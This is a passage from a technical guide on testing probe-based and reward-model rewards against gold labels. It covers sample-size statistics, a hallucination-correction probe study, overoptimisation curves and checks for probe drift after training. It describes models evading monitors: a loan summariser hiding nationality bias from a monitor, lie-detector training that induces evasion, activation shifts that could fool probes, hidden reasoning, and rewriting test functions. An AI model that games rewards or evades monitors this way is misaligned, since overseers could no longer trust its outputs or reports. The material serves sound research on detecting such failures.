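labels. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives 1,055. A rise from 5% to 10% needs only about 430, but a rise from 5% to 6% needs more than 8,000. Checking many checkpoints also produces false alarms. With ten comparisons at the 5% level and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the comparisons are independent. A stricter level of 0.5% for each comparison fixes this but raises the requirement for the 5% to 8% case to about 1,800.

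A miss rate is measured only over bad outputs, so for a miss rate these figures are numbers of bad outputs. If 10% of outputs are bad, detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 8% takes about 1,055 bad outputs from each checkpoint, which means labelling more than 10,000 outputs from each. Large changes take far fewer. In the worked example, where the miss rate rose from 10% to 70%, a dozen or so bad outputs per checkpoint would probably be enough.

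If the gold measure finds no failures, the developer can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. When the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about $3/n$. The bound is about 1% after 300 outputs without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

The lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) raised no false alarms on about 300 validation examples, at a threshold that caught 50% to 60% of lies. On the much larger full dataset, a threshold that caught half of the lies had a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. In that study, whether training made the model honest or evasive depended on the share of lies the detector caught and on how strongly training penalised drift from the starting model.

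The bound also assumes that the gold measure catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, 300 clean labels bound the true rate at about 1.7%, not 1%. Outputs for the same prompt often fail together, so with $m$ outputs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ outputs provide about as much evidence as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For 300 outputs from 30 prompts with a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 55, and the bound rises to about 5%. Using more prompts is therefore better than sampling more outputs per prompt.

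### A probe reward for correcting hallucinations

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight chat model from Google, to correct false claims in its own long answers. The prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 fact-heavy questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also used LongFact++ to evaluate hallucination probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, provided the reference labels. It extracted the checkable claims from each answer and labelled each claim as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. It checked every claim twice, and Prasad and colleagues kept a label only when both runs agreed. Claims labelled not supported count as hallucinations, and they made up 22.9% of the starting model's nearly 5 million claims.

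They then fitted four probes, which were small attention-based networks rather than linear probes, to Gemini's labels using the starting model's activations. Two form a monitor, where one locates each claim and the other estimates whether it is false. When the monitor flags a claim, the model has to write a short passage that maintains, corrects or retracts it. The other two supply the reward, one for corrections and one for retractions. Prasad and colleagues fitted these two on about 489,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions that Gemini had graded.

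During the 360 training steps, the probes ran on a frozen copy of the starting model. The starting model also judged the passages and withheld most or all of the reward from those that were illegible or too vague. The reward pipeline cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps. If Gemini had graded every passage, the web searches alone would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts. This applies to the trained model combined with the monitor, with corrections and retractions inserted into the text as the model writes. For each flagged claim, the system generated 32 candidate passages and used the reward probes to choose one. Prasad and colleagues split the reduction into three parts:

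| Setting | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction added |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Minus those that the insertions fix or retract, plus true claims wrongly changed | 7.4 | 13 points |

The counts are averages over three training seeds. Only the 10 points measure a change in what the model writes unaided. The 35 points come from the insertions' effect on later text, because a model that has just corrected a claim is less likely to build on it. Much of this effect does not require training. Prasad and colleagues report in their online account of the work that inserting corrections into the starting model's answers gave an in-context reduction of 24.9%. With the monitor and insertions, the starting model's total reduction was about 31%. Ordinary fine-tuning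 on the probes' labelled data gave a 39.4% reduction in the same system but none in the model's unaided answers, though they evaluated that comparison on only one seed.

### What the labels say about these probes

On unaided answers, the monitor caught about 62% of the starting model's hallucinations and 61% of the trained model's. The number it missed fell slightly, from 6.6 to 6.2 per answer, whereas in the worked example the number of misses more than tripled. When the system inserted corrections, the monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, compared with 62% for the starting model, but the number it missed per answer still fell.

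This is good evidence that the monitor kept working, but its scores were not used as the reward. The equivalent check for the reward probes would compare their scores with Gemini's grades, passage by passage, for both models. Prasad and colleagues report that, according to Gemini's grades, the share of correctly flagged hallucinations that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52% with a single passage per flagged claim. This shows that the behaviour improved by Gemini's standard, but not whether the reward probes overstated the improvement.

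As a side effect of training, the model stopped standing by true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. It had stood by them about 37% of the time before training, and it never did afterwards in any of the three seeds. The reward rule probably explains this, because standing by a claim earned no reward, while a clear, specific correction or retraction always earned some. The monitor made about 1.3 false flags per answer, compared with about 9.6 correct ones, and the 58% figure already deducts the true claims that the model changed.

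Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the model had reduced hallucinations in less desirable ways, such as by making fewer claims overall. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the starting model 63.6, so it had not become terse. With insertions, the average fell to 59.1, which they attribute to the model becoming more cautious.

In a blind preference test on unaided answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw 999 pairs of answers in random order and chose between them on completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy. It preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9% of pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 54%. This rules out a large loss of quality but not a small one. The trained model made 10% fewer false claims, so a stronger preference for its answers might have been expected. Either the difference in accuracy had little effect on Gemini's choices, or the answers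 got slightly worse in some other way. Neither this test nor the first claim count could have revealed the side effect on true claims, because both used answers without insertions.

Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most about a point, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In about 3% of answers with insertions, an early correction that contradicted the premise of the question derailed the rest of the text. In one answer, the model wrote that it did not know a legal case it was in the middle of describing, and then kept retracting its own statements.

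Prasad and colleagues also checked the activations by using the reward probes to choose the best of 32 passages for each flagged claim, once with the starting model's activations and once with the trained model's. Gemini judged about 55% of the caught hallucinations to be fixed or properly retracted with either set. They describe this as a single-seed comparison, although their full results list three seeds that agree. The two sets of activations led to about equally good choices, but this does not establish that the probe scores stayed the same.

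Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, though they note that further optimisation could change this. Their results support the conclusion for 360 steps of training with a frozen source of activations, if Gemini's labels are sound.

### Labels that share the probe's errors

Gemini labelled both the data used to fit the probes and the outputs used to evaluate the trained model, with the same prompts and tools. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of their labels are therefore consistent with one another by construction. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of false claim as correct, the probes learn to do the same, and training may lead the model to write more of these claims. The evaluation would also count them as correct, so the reported improvement would be too large. The worked example with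 the probe's flags also applies here, with Gemini's labels in place of the flags and the truth in place of the gold measure.

Errors in Gemini's grading do less damage if their rate stays constant than if it changes with training. If Gemini catches 80% of false claims both before and after training and never mislabels a true one, the measured percentage reduction in false claims is still correct. Grading corrections also involves judgement. In one published example, the model replaced an invented road accident with a general statement about the causes of blood loss. Gemini graded this as a successful fix, but a stricter reviewer might have called it a retraction.

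Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand, repeating the web searches and judging whether Gemini's labels made sense. They do not report how often they agreed with Gemini. Separate agreement rates for the starting and trained models would show whether Gemini's errors had changed between the two. The reviewers would need to judge the examples without seeing Gemini's verdict or its reasons, since a plausible explanation can persuade someone to accept a wrong label.

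Replacing Gemini entirely with human reviewers would take a lot of work. About 27.6% of the starting model's claims were hallucinations, compared with 24.9% of the trained model's. By the formula above, reviewers would have to label about 4,200 claims per model to confirm a gap of that size, and more if claims in the same answer tend to be wrong together.

Combining Gemini's labels with human labels takes less human labelling. The developer averages Gemini's labels over all claims, has humans label a random subset, and adds the average difference on that subset (human minus Gemini). The uncertainty then depends mainly on how often the two disagree. If they disagree on 5% of claims, about 1,100 human labels per model are enough. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but they are less likely than Gemini to make the same ones as the probes, which learned from Gemini.

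Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues carried out the study, published a viewer with the model's answers from before and after training, so anyone can relabel the claims in them. Because the viewer covers only selected prompts, relabelling could expose errors in Gemini's labels but wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how common they are.

### When people dispute the label

Deception is much harder to label than a false date in a biography. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. The same false statement could also come from a mistake or a habit learned in training, and the transcript may look identical in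 all these cases.

In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a model trained against a monitor summarises loan applications, and another copy of it decides on each loan from the summary. The training data reward decisions that favour certain nationalities, but the monitor penalises any explicit mention of nationality. The trained model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide the information, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing more critically about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say finding out which it was would take further investigation.

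Role-play causes similar disagreements. MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, adding stage directions about its posture and expression. MASK would count this as dishonest, but a model playing a character may be no more dishonest than a novelist writing a liar's dialogue. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts seemed realistic, and most models rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. They caution that the question may have drawn the models' attention to the artificial setting.

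A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini said that it was Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise, even though it readily dropped its role in the MASK scenarios. They interpret this as a change of belief. A labeller who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would have marked an honest answer as a lie.

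These disputes affect the comparison between the starting and trained models because training can change the share of disputed cases. Suppose 200 of the starting model's 1,000 outputs are clearly deceptive and 20 are disputed, while the trained model produces 80 clear cases and 150 disputed ones in the same number of outputs. If only the clear cases count, deception fell by 60%. If the disputed cases count too, it rose from 220 to 230. Training against a readout may well produce this pattern, because evasive or misleading answers are less likely to trigger a detector fitted on outright lies. The developer should fix the labelling rules before training, have at least two people label each output independently, and report the disputed cases separately for each model.

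A narrower concept can make labelling easier. In the coding tasks that Wong and colleagues used, the unwanted behaviour was redefining the function that runs the tests, which is a concrete event in the code. For deception, Smith and colleagues consider a broader category that counts any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. This makes examples easier to collect, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes in that context, so the problems with role-play and changed beliefs remain.

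The model's written reasoning can also be used to label deception, since a stated plan to mislead someone is usually clear evidence of it. But any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention is labelled as honest. If training made the model stop writing down its plans, the measured rate of deception would fall even if the deception continued.

Changing the situation and seeing how the answer changes is more informative. If the model lies only when the listener has no way of checking, it is probably taking into account what the listener knows. Testing this takes several extra runs for each output, so the 1,055 labels needed to detect a rise from 5% to 8% would require several thousand runs per checkpoint.

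## Comparing the readout reward with a more trusted reward

Labels from one checkpoint show how often the readout is wrong at that point in training, but not whether further training would help or harm. A developer can check this by measuring the readout score and the gold measure after different amounts of optimisation and plotting both. Both usually rise at first, but if optimisation against an imperfect score continues, the gold measure can level off and then fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Most of the evidence on it comes from reward models, networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

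### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold reward model picked the better response in each pair. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

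They used two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n responses and leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes them. For both, the horizontal axis is

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting model averages zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the starting model's average response.

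Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain in gold reward per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. In the formula for reinforcement learning, α is the gold reward at $d = 1$, and the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. This formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near the origin.

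They link the two coefficients to different errors in the proxy. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Choosing a response for its high proxy score then means choosing partly for lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed, the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

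If the noise variance is a quarter of the gold variance, 80% of any gain in the proxy score is real, however far optimisation goes. Such noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score, but it cannot make the gold reward fall. The gold reward falls only if the link between proxy and gold weakens among high-scoring responses. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of all its training examples. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to such errors.

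One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Results for a single question are too noisy to show a trend, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

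Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one, while best-of-n stays close to the starting model. The same d therefore represents different amounts of optimisation for the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher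 peak.

### Later revisions

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of labelled data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy is based on M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the gain in gold reward satisfies

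$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the chance that any given response is a plausible answer to a new prompt. The K limit applies because a model that stays near its starting distribution cannot put much weight on the best responses. The M limit applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. The best of 2M normal draws beats the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$.

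So the useful amount of KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward for each proxy with n up to 8,192. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variance in those peaks, depending on the proxy's size, the noise in the labels and the method of optimisation. Fits in M or $\sqrt{M}$ were much worse. For the smallest proxy, a fit in $\log M$ was statistically indistinguishable from the fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

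They did not train a language model against any of the proxies. Their alternative to best-of-n gives more weight to high-scoring responses in a fixed pool, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but does not update the model's parameters. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

Their model also affects how to interpret a falling gold-reward curve. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so its average equals the average gold reward however the responses are chosen. With this proxy, the gold reward levels off but never falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the eventual fall a "structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective. That seems too strong, because the fall depends on the proxy's high scores being poor estimates,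 and a developer can test whether they are.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar falls at high KL divergence in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model. A developer who uses a probe only to label preference pairs, as Wehner and Fritz did, should therefore plot the same curves.

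Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, challenge the assumption that every error in a reward does harm. They analyse policy-gradient training in a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite set of possible outputs and exact gradients. They sort errors by their effect on the gold reward:

- An error is usually harmless if the output's score is below the starting model's average score, because training seldom makes such outputs more likely. An error on an output that the starting model almost never writes is also harmless, provided training does not go on too long.
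- An error can help if it gives a low score to a mediocre output. In one experiment, the best output had a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the starting model wrote the mediocre output much more often than the best one, training on the true rewards got stuck on the mediocre output. Training on a proxy that scored the mediocre output at −1 moved straight to the best one.
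- An error does harm if it gives a bad output a higher score than the best one. It can also do harm if the bad output's score is merely above average, since training may stall there.

AUROC can be misleading for a readout reward even before training, because it counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. A falsehood probe that marks vague but true answers as false would have a lower AUROC, but training against it might push the model towards specific true answers. A probe that gives above-average reward to one common kind of false answer might have a better AUROC and do more damage.

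Shang and colleagues used this to build a modified accuracy measure that ignores a ranking error if the worse output still scores below the starting model's average. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each and checked which accuracy measure best predicted the gain in gold reward. Their measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This matches what Wong and colleagues found for monitors.

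### Building the curves for a readout reward

Gao and colleagues' gold model both labels the proxy's training data and judges the results. If the same labeller labels a probe's training data and evaluates the trained model, as Gemini did for Prasad and colleagues, the gap between the curves cannot show the labeller's errors. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation. The gold measure should therefore come from a different source than the probe's labels.

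The two scores also need a common scale. A probe's raw score has no natural unit, while the gold measure might be the share of claims that are false. The developer can use the starting model's outputs to fit a line or curve that predicts the gold measure from the readout score, then apply the same conversion at every later checkpoint. The readout curve then shows the predicted gold reward. The conversion accounts for ordinary noise in the probe, so a gap that opens later has some other cause.

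Before training, the developer should check that the readout's scores vary between outputs for the same prompt. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* found that accuracy and calibration on held-out examples were not enough for a probe to work as a reward. A probe can classify those examples well and still give almost the same reward to everything the current model writes, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost no signal. The paper therefore also measured the variance of the reward on the starting model's outputs. If the rewards barely vary, both curves would stay flat, and a developer could mistake that for a robust readout.

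Three settings are worth varying.

Checkpoints saved during training provide the points on the main curve. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root d therefore grows roughly in proportion to the steps, so checkpoints taken at regular intervals are about evenly spaced along the d axis. About ten checkpoints is a reasonable start. The readout score and KL divergence take little compute, so the developer can measure them at every step. They can also save the weights often enough to go back and label more checkpoints where the curves begin to separate. Using the same prompts at each checkpoint removes some of the noise. For best-of-n, where KL divergence grows with $\log n$, the values of n should increase by a constant factor.

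Comparing runs with two or three strengths of the KL penalty at equal d would show whether the penalty changes the outcome or only delays it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on how much KL divergence the model had reached, regardless of the penalty, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping early. It also left a larger gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this could be sensitive to their training settings. Lie-detector rewards seem to behave differently, since *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* found that the penalty's strength helped determine whether the model became honest or evasive.

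The KL divergence alone does not show what changed. Prasad and colleagues calculated it separately for claims their labeller marked as supported and as unsupported. It was 10% to 20% larger on unsupported claims, though the figure varied a lot between training seeds. A developer who wants a targeted change can check whether the divergence is concentrated on the claims they meant to change.

A developer can vary the number of probe labels to see whether more data would move the peak. Gao and colleagues' proxies were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times did not help, but training on four times as much data did. Probes may need less data because the network they read has already learned many relevant features. Prasad and colleagues also argue that a very simple probe can learn fewer wrong rules than a large reward model. Gao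 and colleagues found that larger proxies were more robust, but their smaller proxies also had worse features to work with, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Nobody seems to have measured the full curve for probes of different sizes, so a developer has to test the effect of size directly.

Labels for fitting a probe are cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a probe as a reward and fitted it with 3,766 labels on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43 from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The training runs cost more, so a developer can fit probes on, say, 125, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 labels, compare them all with best-of-n, and run reinforcement learning with only two of them.

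The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far to optimize against each probe. With 500 comparisons and p = 1, the useful KL divergence would be about $\log 500 = 6.2$. With p = 0.01, it would be about $\log 5 = 1.6$. Best-of-n reaches 1.6 at around n = 12 but reaches 6.2 only when n is more than 1,000. The formula doesn't give a usable limit because nobody knows p for a real set of labels, and a probe is usually fitted on labelled responses, not on comparisons.

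### A worked example with best-of-n

Best-of-n is a useful first test because it needs no training. Its KL divergence also has a simple formula. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score, and let u be an output's rank among the starting model's outputs for that prompt, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. The highest of n random ranks has density $n u^{n-1}$, compared with a density of 1 for a single random output. The KL divergence is therefore

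$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comparison assumes that the gold reward follows the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.3, and that the converted readout score rises in a straight line whose slope equals the gold reward's initial slope. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rise roughly in a straight line, with a slight downward bend.

| n | KL divergence | d | Converted readout score | Gold reward | Gap |
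|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.77 |

By the formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = 1/0.6 = 1.67$, which is a KL divergence of 2.78, or n of about 43. From there to n = 256, the gold reward falls by 8% while the readout score rises by 28%. The gold reward is still higher than at the start, so comparing only the first and last rows would show an improvement.

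A fall like this means that the outputs with the highest readout scores have a lower gold reward, on average, than some outputs with lower scores. Best-of-n selects on the readout score alone, so the gold reward at each n is a weighted average of the gold reward at each rank, with more weight on the top ranks as n grows. If the average gold reward never decreased as the readout score rose, the curve could not fall.

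The developer can reuse one pool of outputs for every n. If the pool has N outputs for a prompt, the output ranked r-th from the bottom is the best of a random subset of n with probability $\binom{r-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$. Averaging the gold reward with these weights gives the best-of-n gold reward for every n up to N. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both use this kind of estimator. It requires a gold reward for every output, but a developer with few labels can label a sample drawn more heavily from the top ranks and reweight.

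The KL formula can overestimate the divergence when many outputs have the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be far lower. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, best-of-n picks the lower-scoring one only when all n samples are that answer. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, but the formula gives 2.78 at n = 43. Long responses rarely tie, but the error matters for readouts tested on single-word or multiple-choice answers.

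### When to stop

Stopping when the gold reward peaks is difficult because a peak is hard to see in noisy data. In the worked example, the gold reward stays between 0.77 and 0.83 from n = 16 to n = 256. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, confirming the fall from 0.83 to 0.77 would take about 3,700 gold labels at each n. The gap changes much more over the same range, from 0.84 to 1.36. If the gap varies between outputs as much as the gold reward does, fewer than 60 gold labels at each n would confirm the change.

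Under the assumptions of the example, a developer can also use the gap to detect the peak. The gap equals $\beta d^2$, which at the peak, $d = \alpha/2\beta$, is exactly half of the readout's predicted gain. If only half of the predicted improvement is real, the developer has already reached the peak. This holds for the best-of-n formula when the readout's predicted gain is linear in $d$. Reinforcement learning follows a different formula, so its threshold has to be estimated from data.

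A stopping rule that does not depend on a formula uses the ratio of the gain in gold reward to the gain in readout score between successive measurements. In the example, this ratio is 0.76 from n = 1 to n = 4, 0.35 and 0.09 for the next two steps, and negative for the step to n = 256. A developer who decides in advance to stop when the ratio falls below 0.25 would stop after measuring n = 43 and go back to n = 16, which has 96% of the peak gold reward and a gap about a third smaller. Stopping a little early loses little gold reward because the curve is flat near its peak.

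The developer should fix the rule and the number of labels per checkpoint before training. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured gold reward favours checkpoints that scored high by chance, so the developer should label new outputs from the chosen checkpoint before reporting its result.

A developer who sees a growing gap can retrain the reward model instead of stopping. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of splitting the optimisation into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh data for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$. They had not tested these assumptions. Retraining in this way reduces the losses that come from β but not those from noise, which is part of α.

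### What best-of-n leaves out

Best-of-n selects among outputs sampled from the starting model. It changes no weights, so a given text keeps the same activations and the same readout score. It can find outputs that the readout scores too highly, but it cannot show whether training has changed the activations so that the readout measures something else. A readout could therefore pass a best-of-n test at any n and still fail after 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

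The published curves for reinforcement learning also don't show what happens when a model can raise its score by changing its activations. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was a separate network whose weights stayed fixed while the language model trained. Shang and colleagues also assume a reward that depends only on the output. These results apply most directly to a probe on a frozen copy of the starting model, where changes in the trained model's activations cannot raise the score.

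KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models assign to text, so it does not measure such changes either. A model could shift its activations at the probe's layer and compensate in later layers, and a KL penalty would not prevent this. On the plot, the readout score would jump while d changed little and gold reward stayed the same.

Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n can still show that training did more than select among the starting model's outputs. The two methods looked similar in Gao and colleagues' plots of gold reward against proxy score, so the developer can use the best-of-n curve as a rough baseline. In the worked example, a readout score of 1.67 corresponds to a gold reward of 0.83. If a trained model reaches the same score with a gold reward of 0.4, selection does not explain the gap. Running the trained model's outputs through the starting model and scoring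 them with the probe can then help identify the cause. The score will be lower on the starting model if training moved the activations, but it may not be if training led to new kinds of output.

### Curves that have not turned down

If the gold reward is still rising when the measurements end, it may peak at a larger KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula peaks at d = 5, a KL divergence of 25. Reaching that peak would take n of about 200 billion, so the curve would still be rising in any practical best-of-n test. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences. Its formula peaks at d = 10.3 with the coefficients from the worked example, although in practice each method has its own fitted values.

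Rare behaviour is another reason for caution. If the starting model writes a certain kind of bad but highly scored output once in a million responses, that output will appear in only about one in 4,000 pools of 256 responses. But reinforcement learning can make it more common over many steps, once something similar has earned a high reward. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very improbable outputs have a negligible effect, but only below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

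The gold reward can also keep rising when the readout is already failing. At n = 16 in the worked example, the gold reward has risen at every step and is close to its peak, but 41% of the improvement that the readout predicts is not real. Prasad and colleagues found that the rates of fixed and retracted claims were still rising at n = 256, and that the rate of fixed claims was still rising at the last training step. Their results therefore show improvement within that range, but not where any peak would be.

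Extrapolating the formulas does not solve this. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction covered only best-of-n with one family of models. They also say that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might break down once models can. A model that learned to manipulate the proxy late in training could show a smooth rising curve until then. The curves therefore support a readout only up to the KL divergence and readout score that the gold labels covered, and a developer who trains past that point needs new labels.

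## Applying the original probe to the trained model

The developer runs the original probe on the trained model and compares the results with those stored before training. This tests whether the model has raised its readout score by changing its activations, which best-of-n cannot show. If the probe does worse, the fix depends on the cause. The developer needs a new threshold if the scores have shifted, or a new probe if the concept's direction has changed. Neither helps if the activations no longer carry information about the concept.

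### Running the probe

The developer should keep the normalization constants stored with the original probe, not recompute them on the trained model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, divides every activation by a constant estimated once, before training. If a probe instead subtracts an average activation, recomputing that average on the trained model would cancel any shift that all the activations share. The probe would then pass the test, while a monitor still using the old constants might flag nothing.

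The test needs both the labelled text stored before training and a fresh sample of the trained model's outputs with gold labels. The new outputs are closer to what a monitor would process in use. If the probe fails on the stored text, the activations have changed, because the text, labels and probe are the same as before. If it still works on the stored text but fails on the new outputs, the model has probably learned a kind of behaviour that the probe never covered.

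If the reward probe took its input from a frozen copy of the starting model, its scores for a given text cannot have changed. Running it on the trained model instead tests whether the developer can also use it to monitor that model.

For each set, the developer should record the average and spread of the scores for positive cases and for negative cases, the AUROC, and the hit rate and false alarm rate at the old threshold. A change in the hit rate alone could come from either a shift in the scores or a loss of signal.

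### Offset, rotation and loss

Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with an average of +2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones, a spread (standard deviation) of 1 and a threshold of 0. The hit rate is 97.7%. For the AUROC, let $d'$ be the gap between the two averages divided by the spread, here 4. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is also normal, with an average of $d'$ and a spread of $\sqrt{2}$ in the same units. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

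$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For $d' = 4$ this gives 0.998.

If training moves all the scores down by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. The hit rate falls to 2.3%, but the gap between the averages and the AUROC stay at 4 and 0.998. A new threshold of −4 would restore the original hit rate.

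A rotation by an angle $\alpha$ shrinks the gap to $4\cos\alpha$. Tsatsos derives this rule for classes that form round clouds of equal size in activation space. The next table also assumes that the clouds rotate about their midpoint, which therefore stays on the threshold.

| Change in the trained model | Average scores | Hit rate at 0 | AUROC, original probe | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
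| None | +2, −2 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Offset of −4 | −2, −6 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Rotation of 35° | +1.64, −1.64 | 94.9% | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Rotation of 80° | +0.35, −0.35 | 63.6% | 0.688 | 0.998 |
| Loss of 83% of the gap | +0.35, −0.35 | 63.6% | 0.688 | 0.688 |

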